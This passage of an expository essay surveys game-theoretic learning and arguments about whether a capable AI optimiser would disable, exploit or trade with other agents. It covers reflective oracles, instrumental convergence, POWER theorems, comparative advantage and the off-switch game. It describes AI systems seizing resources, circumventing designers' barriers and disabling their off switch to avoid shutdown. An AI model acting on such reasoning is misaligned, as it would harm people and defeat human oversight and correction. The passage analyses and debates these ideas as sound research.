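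*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows how general the difficulty is. Its theorem concerns neutral sets of strategies. Roughly, a neutral set doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats players and actions alike, and includes trivial variations of its members. It must also contain a non-randomising counterpart of each randomising strategy. In many repeated games, players who optimise against beliefs based on such sets each choose a strategy the other had ruled out. Nachbar's later *Beliefs in Repeated Games* extends the result to a larger class of games.

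Nachbar illustrates the problem with a version of Matching Pennies in which each player thinks the other always shows heads, always shows tails or tosses a fair coin every day. Suppose that A considers these equally likely and sees B show heads on the first day. That rules out "always tails" and leaves "always heads" with probability 2/3 and the coin with probability 1/3. A now expects heads the next day with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, so it shows heads to match. If A also showed heads on the first day, B makes the same calculation and switches to tails to avoid matching. When A sees tails, only the coin hypothesis is left. Any choice is equally good against a coin, so A may keep showing heads. B then shows tails every day, and A loses every day while still certain that the odds are even.

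The same thing can happen when both players want to match. If A opens with heads and B with tails, each switches to the other's opening choice, so they mismatch again. This can go on forever, even though both players are optimising and a mismatch is the outcome they least want.

The result in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) places no restriction on what the players believe or how they learn. The paper uses a version of Matching Pennies with prizes that the players value differently. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

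As in the original game, both players can predict well only if at least one of them randomises. But a rational player randomises only when its options are exactly equal in value. Suppose B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127. Then B will toss a coin only if

0.127 *u*(buy cone) + 0.873 *u*(eat chips) = 0.127 *u*(drink coke) + 0.873 *u*(buy shake)

where *u* is B's utility for each outcome. On any given day B can have reached only finitely many different forecasts, because only finitely many histories of play are possible. If B's utilities were drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance that they satisfy the equation for any of those forecasts is zero. B therefore almost certainly doesn't randomise, and neither does A, so at least one of them is predicting badly.

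This argument assumes that the players ignore the future, but Foster and Young prove a similar result for players who plan ahead. In the games they construct, the forecasts differ substantially from the true probabilities a positive fraction of the time. An outside observer could still see regular behaviour. For example, if each player of ordinary Matching Pennies responds to how often the other has shown heads so far, the long-run frequency of heads approaches one half for both, even though neither randomises.

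### AIXI and its missing hypothesis

Marcus Hutter's idealised learner, AIXI, shows the same difficulty especially clearly. It considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, including every computable opponent. It gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions, updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

AIXI itself is not computable, however. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this by another diagonal argument. If a program could compute AIXI's choices, a computable environment could run that program, give no reward as long as AIXI followed its own policy, and give a reward once it deviated. AIXI would learn to expect no reward from its policy, so the policy could no longer be the best one by AIXI's own calculation.

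AIXI is more powerful than the environments it considers, so an environment that contains a second AIXI can fall outside its hypotheses. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, guarantees that assume the true environment is among the hypotheses then no longer apply. AIXI can learn to predict any computable opponent, but it is not guaranteed to learn to predict another AIXI. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2015), Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor consider this a fundamental flaw in AIXI as a definition of optimal learning in the real world.

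### How a reflective oracle works

An oracle, in computer science, is an imaginary device that answers questions which no program could answer alone. The reflective oracle of Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano answers only questions of the form "Is the probability that program *M* outputs 1 greater than *p*?" *M* can toss coins, and it can also consult the same oracle, so a program can ask about itself. For a program that always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the rules are:

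- if the probability is above *p*, the oracle answers yes;
- if the probability is below *p*, it answers no;
- if the probability is exactly *p*, it can answer either way, at random.

Now consider a program designed to create a paradox. It asks the oracle whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never outputs 1, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so that answer is wrong too. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. The rules allow a random answer at this threshold, so there is no contradiction. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that some oracle satisfies the rules for every question at once.

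A can use such an oracle to choose its move. Measure payoffs from 0 to 1, and let *u*(heads) and *u*(tails) be A's expected payoffs from its two options. A writes a program *E* that outputs 1 with probability

[*u*(heads) − *u*(tails) + 1] / 2

The probability that *E* outputs 1 is above one half exactly when heads is the better choice for A. A asks the oracle whether the probability is above one half, then shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. B does the same with its own payoffs. *E* refers to B's program, which refers to A's, but each agent avoids an endless loop by asking a single question and stopping.

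In Matching Pennies, let *r* be the probability that A shows heads and *q* the probability that B does. With a payoff of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, A's *E* outputs 1 with probability *q*, and B's outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*. If *q* were above one half, A would always show heads, so B would always show tails and *q* would be 0. If *q* were below one half, A would always show tails, so B would always show heads and *q* would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so *q* must be one half, and *r* must be one half for the same reason. Both players therefore play the equilibrium, and the randomness comes entirely from the oracle.

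The same holds for other one-shot games with finitely many players and actions. Agents that choose in this way play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. A can treat B as an ordinary part of its environment, like a valve, and still predict it correctly. The oracle determines which equilibrium the agents reach. In the Stag Hunt, both hunters go for the stag with some oracles and for hares with others. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents defect with any reflective oracle, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

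### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues used this device to solve the grain-of-truth problem. Their class consists of every strategy that a program can carry out with access to one particular reflective oracle. It includes all computable strategies, such as Tit for Tat and all its variations.

The class contains its own best responses. Suppose A knows that B's strategy is in the class but not which strategy it is. Each strategy corresponds to a program, so A can list them all and give each a positive probability. Some of the programs never produce an output, and the oracle assigns their missing probability to the possible moves. With the oracle's help, A can compute a forecast that combines all the listed strategies, so the program that produces the forecast is also in the class. A can then estimate the value of each of its own actions against this forecast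 and ask the oracle which is better, as in Matching Pennies. This procedure is also a program with access to the oracle, so A's best response is in the class, and a B that reasons in the same way has already given it a positive probability.

This does not contradict the impossibility results. Nachbar's theorem requires every randomising strategy to have a non-randomising counterpart, and some strategies in this class have none. Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs that can be any real number in a range, but here the payoffs must be computable. The oracle also influences the forecasts, so it can make two actions exactly equal in value, which the players need in order to randomise.

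### What the agents converge to

Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell when a guess has become accurate. The program takes the first *k* questions in a list and considers answer probabilities in steps of 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>. It runs the programs that the questions are about for *k* steps, rejects answers that contradict the results, and backtracks when it gets stuck. For three questions there are 9³ = 729 combinations of answers, and for ten there are more than 10<sup>30</sup>. The program need not try them all, but the algorithm is impractical and serves to prove that the answers can be approximated.

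Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, fill gaps in the 2016 paper and prove two convergence results. One is for a known game that the players repeat forever while observing each other's moves. If every player is Bayesian and has beliefs that cover the whole class, then for any margin ε, play eventually comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. The 2016 paper suggested this result without properly proving it, and wrongly claimed that each player must know the others are Bayesian.

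If the players don't know what game they are in, ordinary Bayesian learning can fail even when their beliefs contain a grain of truth. A player may be almost certain that any departure from its habits will bring zero reward forever, and so never test that belief. Leike and colleagues describe two such players of Matching Pennies, one that repeats heads, heads, tails and one that always shows heads. Either could win every round with a small change, but neither tries it because both expect to get zero reward from then on.

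The second convergence result therefore uses Thompson sampling. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes it explore enough to escape such habits. In any computable game, even one that never repeats, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of its best response approaches 1. But the players generally don't learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes. If A never attacks B, A may never learn how B would respond, so its estimate of *D*, the value of trying to disable B, can stay wrong even once it predicts B's everyday behaviour accurately.

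Both results assume that all the players use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might hold for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. They also apply the construction to an agent that predicts its own future choices. For separately built optimisers with nothing in common, the theorems show that consistent mutual prediction is possible, but give no reason to expect it.

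Convergence to equilibrium also doesn't guarantee an efficient outcome. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that two Thompson samplers in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may not end up cooperating, because constant defection is also a Nash equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance. Two agents could therefore learn to predict each other perfectly and still defect in every round.

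## The case that other agents are obstacles

Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma defect because each gains at the other's expense. A more sweeping argument holds that a capable optimiser has reason to disable other agents even when its goal has nothing to do with theirs:

1. More resources and more freedom of action help with almost any final goal.
2. Other agents hold some of those resources and can interfere with the use of the rest.
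3. An agent that deliberates can foresee an attempt to take its resources and resist, so it is a greater obstacle than a passive object.
4. A capable optimiser with unrelated goals will therefore tend to disable or bypass other agents.

In the comparison between *F* and *D* − *K*, the resources A would capture from B raise *D*, and B's interference lowers *F*. The premises omit *K*, A's loss from disabling B, although B's ability to resist is a reason to expect *K* to be high.

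The argument predicts that A may harm B out of indifference, by using up something B needs, or deliberately, by removing B because of what B might do. B would need different defences in the two cases. If A only wants B's coal, it has no further reason to harm B once the coal is gone or A finds an easier supply. But if A expects B to interfere, B is in danger even after handing over the coal, and even if it never owned anything A could use.

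### Means that suit most goals

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from the previous year, Omohundro describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so by its own scoring it should try to prevent that. It should also copy itself onto other machines and gather space, time, matter and energy, which help with almost any goal. A utility function that covers only chess gives no weight to the harm this does to anyone else. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), meaning they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

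*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) lists five ways of getting resources from others: trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder. The drive for resources alone would lead an optimiser to use whichever method left it with the most, and that could well be trade.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) turned the idea into a general thesis called instrumental convergence. Things like survival, resources and better technology raise an agent's chances of achieving many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If both are true, A could be extremely capable and want B's resources without caring about B at all.

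Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes a later example from Bostrom of a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. The machine would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, which include human bodies, and to eliminate potential threats, which may include people. Gallow objects that the thesis treats what would be useful to have as worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by stopping to gather resources.

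People often reply that these costs would be small for a superintelligent machine. Gallow answers that a cost is something the machine doesn't want, so nobody can know its size without knowing the machine's goals. This is right about what the machine might dislike doing, but less convincing about effort, because a more capable machine needs less time and energy to get the same resources, whatever it wants them for.

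Gallow also works out what an agent would do if its desires were random. In a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. But resources are valuable because they can be used in later choices, which a single choice leaves out. When later choices exist, Gallow finds a bias towards keeping them open. Suppose an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for one of nine others. If it values the ten prizes at random, today's is its favourite only one time in ten, so it will usually wait.

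Keeping options open can, however, mean risking death. Suppose an agent must choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that kills it one time in six and otherwise returns it to the same choice. Most of the possible plans start with roulette, so an agent equally likely to adopt any plan will probably choose roulette.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds more truth in the thesis. Every situation gives an agent a set of lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The wider this set, the more power the agent has. Tarsney proves that if one situation offers every lottery another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. It is practically certain to do so if the extra lotteries widen the set in every direction, as more money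 or energy might.

Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that in such cases no complete ranking of situations by power can predict, for every pair, which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving a chance of 1/3 for each of the others. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table gives the agent's expected utility if it values each outcome it wants at 1 and the rest at 0.

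| What the agent wants | Ruling out one outcome | Boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome only | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please does better by ruling out the one outcome it dislikes, while an agent that is hard to please does better by making the one outcome it wants more likely. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent A is can't say which situation A will seek. The first premise is therefore sound for all-purpose resources that an agent can get by giving up little, but much less informative about choices that involve a trade-off.

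### Taking from a region the optimiser does not value

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into theorems. Their model universe consists of separate regions, and each region's state changes in a fixed way with the optimiser's actions there. Some actions require resources and some produce them, and the optimiser can move resources between regions. It scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score.

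Suppose A is indifferent to region *h*, where B lives, and let *u* be the best score A can achieve in the other regions without any resources from *h*. The main theorem assumes that:

- some plan for the other regions would score more than *u*;
- A can get the resources for this plan by acting in *h*;
- acting in *h* pays for itself, so that A gets back whatever it uses there and takes nothing that the plan needs elsewhere.

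Every optimal plan then includes taking resources from *h*. A further theorem covers an optimiser that cares somewhat about *h*. If its scores for the best and worst states of *h* differ by Δ, it still takes the resources as long as the plan for the other regions scores more than *u* + Δ. Suppose A can score 40 without the coal in *h* and 70 with it. If Δ is 20, A takes the coal, because 70 is more than 60. If Δ is 35, the theorem doesn't determine whether A takes it, because 70 is less than 75.

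Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of ones and zeros. A can burn a digit, which destroys it permanently and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip one. Each 1 earns A a point, multiplied by how much A cares about the region. Suppose *h* contains 1010 and the only other region contains 0000. If A is indifferent to *h*, it burns all four digits there and uses the energy to turn the other region into 1111. If A does care about *h*, it wants ones there too, and its best plan leaves at most one zero in *h*. If B wants to keep 1010, which has two zeros, it loses in both cases. A's concern for the region where B lives doesn't protect B unless A also cares about what B wants there.

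Some writers have suggested that a powerful optimiser would leave people alone because space contains far more energy than the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the optimiser could collect energy from both. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it store about 100 million joules. The Earth would be safe only if taking this energy used more resources than it yielded. Their model also predicts that one agent will trade with another, but only while it gains more from trade than it would from force.

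The theorems depend heavily on the assumption that A gains more by taking than it uses up, so they do not apply if B defends *h* well enough to make taking a net loss. In the model, B is also only part of how *h* responds to A's actions, rather than a player, and A has unlimited computing power and already knows those responses. The theorems therefore support the prediction of harm from indifference, but give little reason to think that A would remove B as a rival. Gallow adds that models of this kind ignore any preferences A has about the act itself. A machine that values calculating pi might prefer not to interrupt that work to dismantle people.

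### POWER among several agents

A measure called POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, does without regions and stocks of resources. Alex Turner and colleagues presented it with a set of theorems in 2021, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their model in detail. The POWER of a state is roughly the best future score an agent could get from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

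POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the total reward the best policy earns starting from state *s*, with later rewards discounted by the factor γ. Subtracting *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, leaves only future rewards, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In a simplified case, an agent chooses once among *n* outcomes and values each at random between 0 and 1. Its POWER is then *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.5 with one outcome, 0.75 with three and about 0.91 with ten. Each extra option increases POWER, but the tenth adds less than 0.01. On this measure, an agent that already has many options gains little by removing another agent to get one more.

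Turner and colleagues consider every way of rearranging any given set of rewards among the states. They prove that a state with more options has the greater POWER at least as often as a state with fewer, and that moving towards more options tends to be optimal. An agent in a shutdown state can only stay there, so optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. The researchers conjecture that far-sighted agents will also tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but their theorems concern a single agent and don't establish this.

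*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Jacob Stavrianos and Turner, posting as midco and TurnTrout, 2021) extends the measure to several agents. A player's POWER is the best score it could get against the others' actual strategies, again averaged over its possible goals. Take Matching Pennies, with one point for the winner of each round. If both players always show heads, A wins every time, but B could win every time by switching to tails. Each therefore has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2, although only one point is available per round. In equilibrium, neither player can average more than half a point per round, so the total falls to 1.

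Stavrianos and Turner prove that in every constant-sum game, where the players' scores always add up to the same amount, the players' combined POWER is at least that amount, and equals it only in a Nash equilibrium. As players stop making mistakes that others could exploit, one can gain POWER only if another loses it. This explains why competent rivals limit each other so tightly, but players in a constant-sum game are rivals by definition. Stavrianos and Turner conjectured, but had not proved, that something similar holds when players' goals merely differ.

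In 2022, researchers ran a series of gridworld experiments on agents with unrelated goals. They put two agents, one standing for a human and the other for an AI, on a three-by-three grid. The agents could pass through each other, so neither could block the other. Each agent had its own random reward for each of the 81 combinations of their positions. The human agent first learned the best policy for its rewards while the AI agent moved at random. The researchers then froze the human agent's policy and let the AI agent learn the best response to it. They repeated this with many pairs of reward functions and calculated each agent's POWER in every combination of positions.

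When the two agents always had identical rewards, their POWER was identical. The human agent even had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and the AI agent was in the centre (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914), because the AI agent made better use of the freedom of being in the centre. When their rewards were independent, the correlation between their POWER fell to about −0.5, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. The human agent then did best in the centre with the AI agent stuck in a corner. This opposition disappeared only when the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2.

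Agents with unrelated goals thus came to compete over useful positions, at least in how they valued them. Planning further ahead probably makes such competition more likely, because two far-sighted agents are more likely to want the same positions. In a single-agent maze, the same researchers found that a short-sighted agent had about equal POWER at every junction, while a far-sighted agent's POWER was concentrated in a few central squares.

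The set-up explains part of the result. Each agent's rewards depended on both agents' positions, so the AI agent could lower the human agent's score just by its choice of position. The researchers also assumed that an AI learns so much faster than a person that the person seems to stand still. The human agent therefore never responded to the AI agent, and was not a reflective agent. The researchers considered this a useful model of the long run but not of the transition to it.

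The competition was also one-sided, as the AI agent obstructed the human agent but was barely obstructed in return. The AI agent's POWER hardly depended on where the human agent was, apparently because it could exploit a fixed policy almost perfectly from anywhere. An optimiser with such an advantage has little reason to remove others for getting in its way, though it may still harm them out of indifference.

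### Obstacles that can think

The third premise applies when the other agent can respond. Unlike a river, which stays where it is however A plans to cross it, B may hide what A wants, find allies or strike first. B can also look for mistakes in A's reasoning. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. If B charges this agent one dollar for each move it wants to make, after three moves the agent is back where it started, three dollars poorer and willing to repeat the cycle. Omohundro expects a capable system to find and remove such inconsistencies in itself, so this danger should shrink as A improves.

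Omohundro also expects capable systems to treat barriers as problems to solve. If its designers stop a system from rewriting its own code, it might build other agents to run the modified code. That would get around the barrier, but designers who notice can put up another. A system that foresees this has a reason to act against the designers as well as the barrier, and any resulting harm to them would be intentional.

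But the foresight that makes B a greater obstacle also makes B harder to remove, because B can prepare defences before A acts. Omohundro notes that an agent can even give itself a desire to punish anyone who harms it, however much the punishment harms the agent itself, and reveal this desire to others as a deterrent. Suppose A would score 60 with nothing in its way. A badly placed machine reduces this to 50, and switching it off takes 5 points, so A switches it off and scores 55. A deliberating B reduces A's score to 40, but disabling B takes 25 points, which would leave A with 35. A therefore does better to leave B alone, even though B reduces A's score by twice as much as the machine does.

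Gallow raises two further doubts about whether removing people would suit an agent with random desires. First, such an agent is somewhat biased towards acts that leave less to chance. Trying to eliminate people could leave more to chance than the alternatives, because the result depends on how they respond, even if a world without them might seem more predictable. Second, the agent is biased towards having more choices later, and a future without other deliberating agents might contain fewer choices, because they tend to force more decisions on it. The second doubt is weaker, because a chess player whose king is under constant attack has many decisions to make but lacks the kind of freedom that helps with most goals.

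### From valuing power to attacking

Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help most agents achieve their goals, that many agents will pursue it, and, most strongly, that many will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeed. Thorstad could use more money, for example, but would not rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, out of concern for other people, fairness and the law. Anyone arguing that AI systems will attack people has to show that the systems will lack such concerns, or that the prospect of power will outweigh them.

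Thorstad argues that the theorems about POWER don't show this. Suppose designers replace an agent's shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. It is more plausible that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, and in that case the number of available states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

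Thorstad also objects to counting rearrangements of an agent's rewards. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two numbers changed places, but that doesn't mean this person came close to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make crime any more likely, because that depends on how the agent acquired its values.

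Thorstad expects training on vast amounts of human writing to teach AI systems which means are unacceptable. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer trying to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused. This is weak evidence, since GPT-4o is an old model and an answer to a hypothetical question reveals little about how an agent would act if it had the power. But the objection to counting rearrangements does not depend on this evidence. Gallow makes the related point that a bias towards power can still leave an attack improbable, just as people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034 but very unlikely to pick either.

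These objections mostly concern how common dangerous goals will be, not what an optimiser would do if it had no concern for others. Even then, gaining power need not mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney leaves open exactly when disempowering others becomes a convergent goal.

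Tarsney's results are most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most optimisers would make large sacrifices and take large risks to get such power, unless their prospects were already very good without it. When many agents are about equally strong, seeking power tends to be risky and to close off other opportunities, so the results are much less informative. In both cases, instrumental convergence gives A a reason to value power. Whether A attacks B to get it depends on how well B can resist and how much B is worth to A if left free, and neither follows from the usefulness of power.

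## The case that other agents are worth more as partners

Even an optimiser that could disable every other agent may do better by leaving them free. B may do work that A would otherwise have to do itself, or know something that A needs to find out. If courts will enforce agreements between them, A may gain more from years of trade than from one successful attack. Each possibility raises *F*, A's expected score with B free, but depends on conditions that a very capable A might not meet.

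### Trade with a weaker agent

Trade can benefit A even if A is better than B at everything. Suppose that in an hour A can make 100 pumps or 100 filters, while B can make 1 pump or 4 filters. A gives up one pump for each filter it makes, while B gives up only a quarter of a pump. In the economist David Ricardo's terms, B has a comparative advantage in filters.

Suppose the price is half a pump per filter. B spends its hour making 4 filters and sells them for 2 pumps, twice as many as it could have made in that time. A would have given up 4 pumps to make those filters itself, so it gains 2 pumps an hour by buying them. Both gain at any price between a quarter of a pump and a whole one.

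Now suppose A could seize B's land and build a factory there that yields a net 3 pumps an hour. A would lose the 2 pumps an hour it gains from trade but still come out 1 pump an hour ahead, so trade alone no longer protects B. The resources needed to seize the land might still deter A. If the seizure uses up 10,000 pumps, A needs 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, to recover them, so it would take the land only if it were patient enough to wait that long.

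In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky objects that hopes based on comparative advantage assume everyone's labour will continue to exist. The principle compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of removing the other party and using what it had. European settlers could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land may well have been worth more to the settlers than the trade.

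Yudkowsky also points out that comparative advantage did not keep horses out of glue factories once people had cars, because a horse's work can be worth less than its hay. The same could happen to B without any attack. A will never give more than one pump per filter, so B can earn at most 4 pumps an hour. If B needs 5 pumps an hour to stay alive, it dies, even though every trade benefits both sides.

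A stronger party's wealth doesn't give it a reason to spare a weaker one. The Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that collected all the rest would lose very little by leaving the Earth its share. Yudkowsky compares this to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, which he could easily afford but has no reason to give. People could try to trade for the sunlight, but they would have to offer something that the superintelligence could not get more efficiently in another way, including by using the sunlight itself. This reasoning applies only to a superintelligence that doesn't care about people. If it cared even slightly, having to give up so little would be a strong reason to spare them.

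Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are more optimistic about trade. They argue that the better an AI system is at the things it values most, the more it loses by spending resources on anything else, so its gains from hiring people could grow as it improves. In the example, this depends on how A improves. If A becomes ten times better at making both goods, it still gives up one pump for each filter it makes, and it still gains only 2 pumps an hour from trade. But if its factory on B's land would also be ten times more productive, the land would now yield 30 pumps an hour. If A instead becomes ten times better at making pumps and no better at making filters, it gives up 10 pumps for each filter it makes. Buying 4 filters from B at the old exchange rate then gains it 38 pumps an hour, more than the land would yield. B is therefore safer if A's abilities grow unevenly.

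It also matters which resource A is short of. An AI system that can copy itself is unlikely to run out of time, so Salib and Goldstein expect computer chips or energy to limit what it can do. They imagine a system that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it may hire people to maintain its servers, since they can do this without using specialised chips. But if it is short of energy, people compete with it just by staying alive. If it could maintain the servers with less energy than people use, it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power stations and leave people to starve. They suggest that a capable system might escape this shortage by developing fusion power, but B would have to survive until then.

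### Ants, wolves and jellyfish

People don't trade with ants, and this is often given as a reason to doubt that much more capable machines would trade with people. Grace (2023) argues that the lack of trade isn't because ants are useless, since they could clean the insides of pipes, drive other insects off crops or carry glue into tiny cracks. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, and Grace guesses that $5 a day would be enough to hire it. From the speed at which meat ants strip a carcass, she estimates that such a colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for much less than human cleaners would cost.

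Even a simple exchange with ants would help both sides, such as a plate of honey in the garden if the ants leave the house. People can't make this deal because they can't tell ants what they want or that they would give something in return. Ants may also lack the memory and stable identity to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. People can talk to AI systems and make agreements with them, so the main obstacle to trading with ants wouldn't apply. The two sides wouldn't need to share every concept, since an offer as simple as the honey could be enough.

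Grace accepts that people may end up worse off than ants in another respect, because ants can do many things that people can't, while AI systems may eventually do everything that people can. She still expects people to be useful in various niches for some time. Her argument is a reason to expect *F* to be higher than the ant comparison suggests, but it doesn't reduce what A could gain by disabling B. A might trade with B and still disable it, just as a builder who hired ants to clean the pipes might still pour concrete over their nest.

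Evolutionary biology offers a broader argument for coexistence. Species with conflicting interests often settle into relationships that don't destroy either of them, even if one is far stronger. In some cases both benefit. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among them, and the wolves don't attack the young monkeys, which would be easy prey. Zoologists suspect that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents and that the wolves keep other predators away. People could wipe out bees but have good reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops.

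In other cases, avoiding the other species takes less effort than eliminating it. Swimmers stay away from jellyfish, which no government has tried to exterminate. Most often the stronger species ignores the weaker one, as people ignore most plankton. Proponents add that greater capability makes avoidance and cooperation easier, not only attack, so capability alone is no reason to expect attacks to become more common.

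These examples are weaker evidence than their number suggests. A survey of existing relationships leaves out species that stronger ones have already wiped out. Most plankton have also never occupied anything people wanted, but people and an AI system might both want the same land and electricity. When interests conflict, the stronger side's indifference does little to protect the weaker one, as the harm people have done to many rainforest species shows. Even a relationship that benefits both sides can resemble farming, with the stronger side deciding how the weaker one lives.

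Critics of the argument also point out that people protect bees partly because they have no good substitute for them. A sufficiently capable optimiser could design its own machines, and human bodies would be the best possible tools for few goals. Greater capability therefore makes partners easier to replace, even though it may also make cooperation take less effort.

### What the other agent knows

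B may also be valuable to A as a source of information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this with a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that person wants. The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person's control, for instance by disabling its own off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

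Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its options are then worth:

- **going ahead:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2;
- **switching itself off:** 0;
- **waiting for an informed person:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is best because the person allows the action only when it is good. The robot gains 6 units by leaving the switch alone, although it has no built-in respect for the person's authority. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this incentive is never negative if the person always chooses correctly, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

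The robot's incentive to wait disappears if it is certain what the action is worth. If it knows the value is +10, going ahead and waiting for an informed person both yield 10. If it knows the value is −20, switching itself off and waiting both yield 0. The person can't tell it anything new, and even a small chance that the person will make a mistake gives the robot a reason not to wait.

Mistakes also reduce the value of waiting for an uncertain robot. Let *e* be the probability that the person makes the wrong choice, whether the action is good or bad. In the original example, waiting is worth

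0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−20) = 6 − 14*e*

This is above 0 only if *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%. If the person errs more often than that, the robot does better to switch itself off. The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the fewer mistakes it can tolerate:

| Probability that the action is good | Best result without the person | Result with an infallible person | Error rate above which waiting is worse |
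|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In all but the first row, a robot that doesn't wait goes ahead with the action. A robot that is 99% sure therefore has reason to disable its switch unless the person is right at least 98% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who are more likely to make mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, its incentive to wait is

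Δ = σ² × *S* − |μ| × P(override)

Here μ is the value the robot expects from the action, and σ², the variance of its beliefs, measures its uncertainty. *S* measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value increases, and P(override) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of learning from the person's choice. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it for reasons unrelated to the action's value. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler's choices reveal little about whether the car is driving well, so it has good reason not to let the toddler switch it off.

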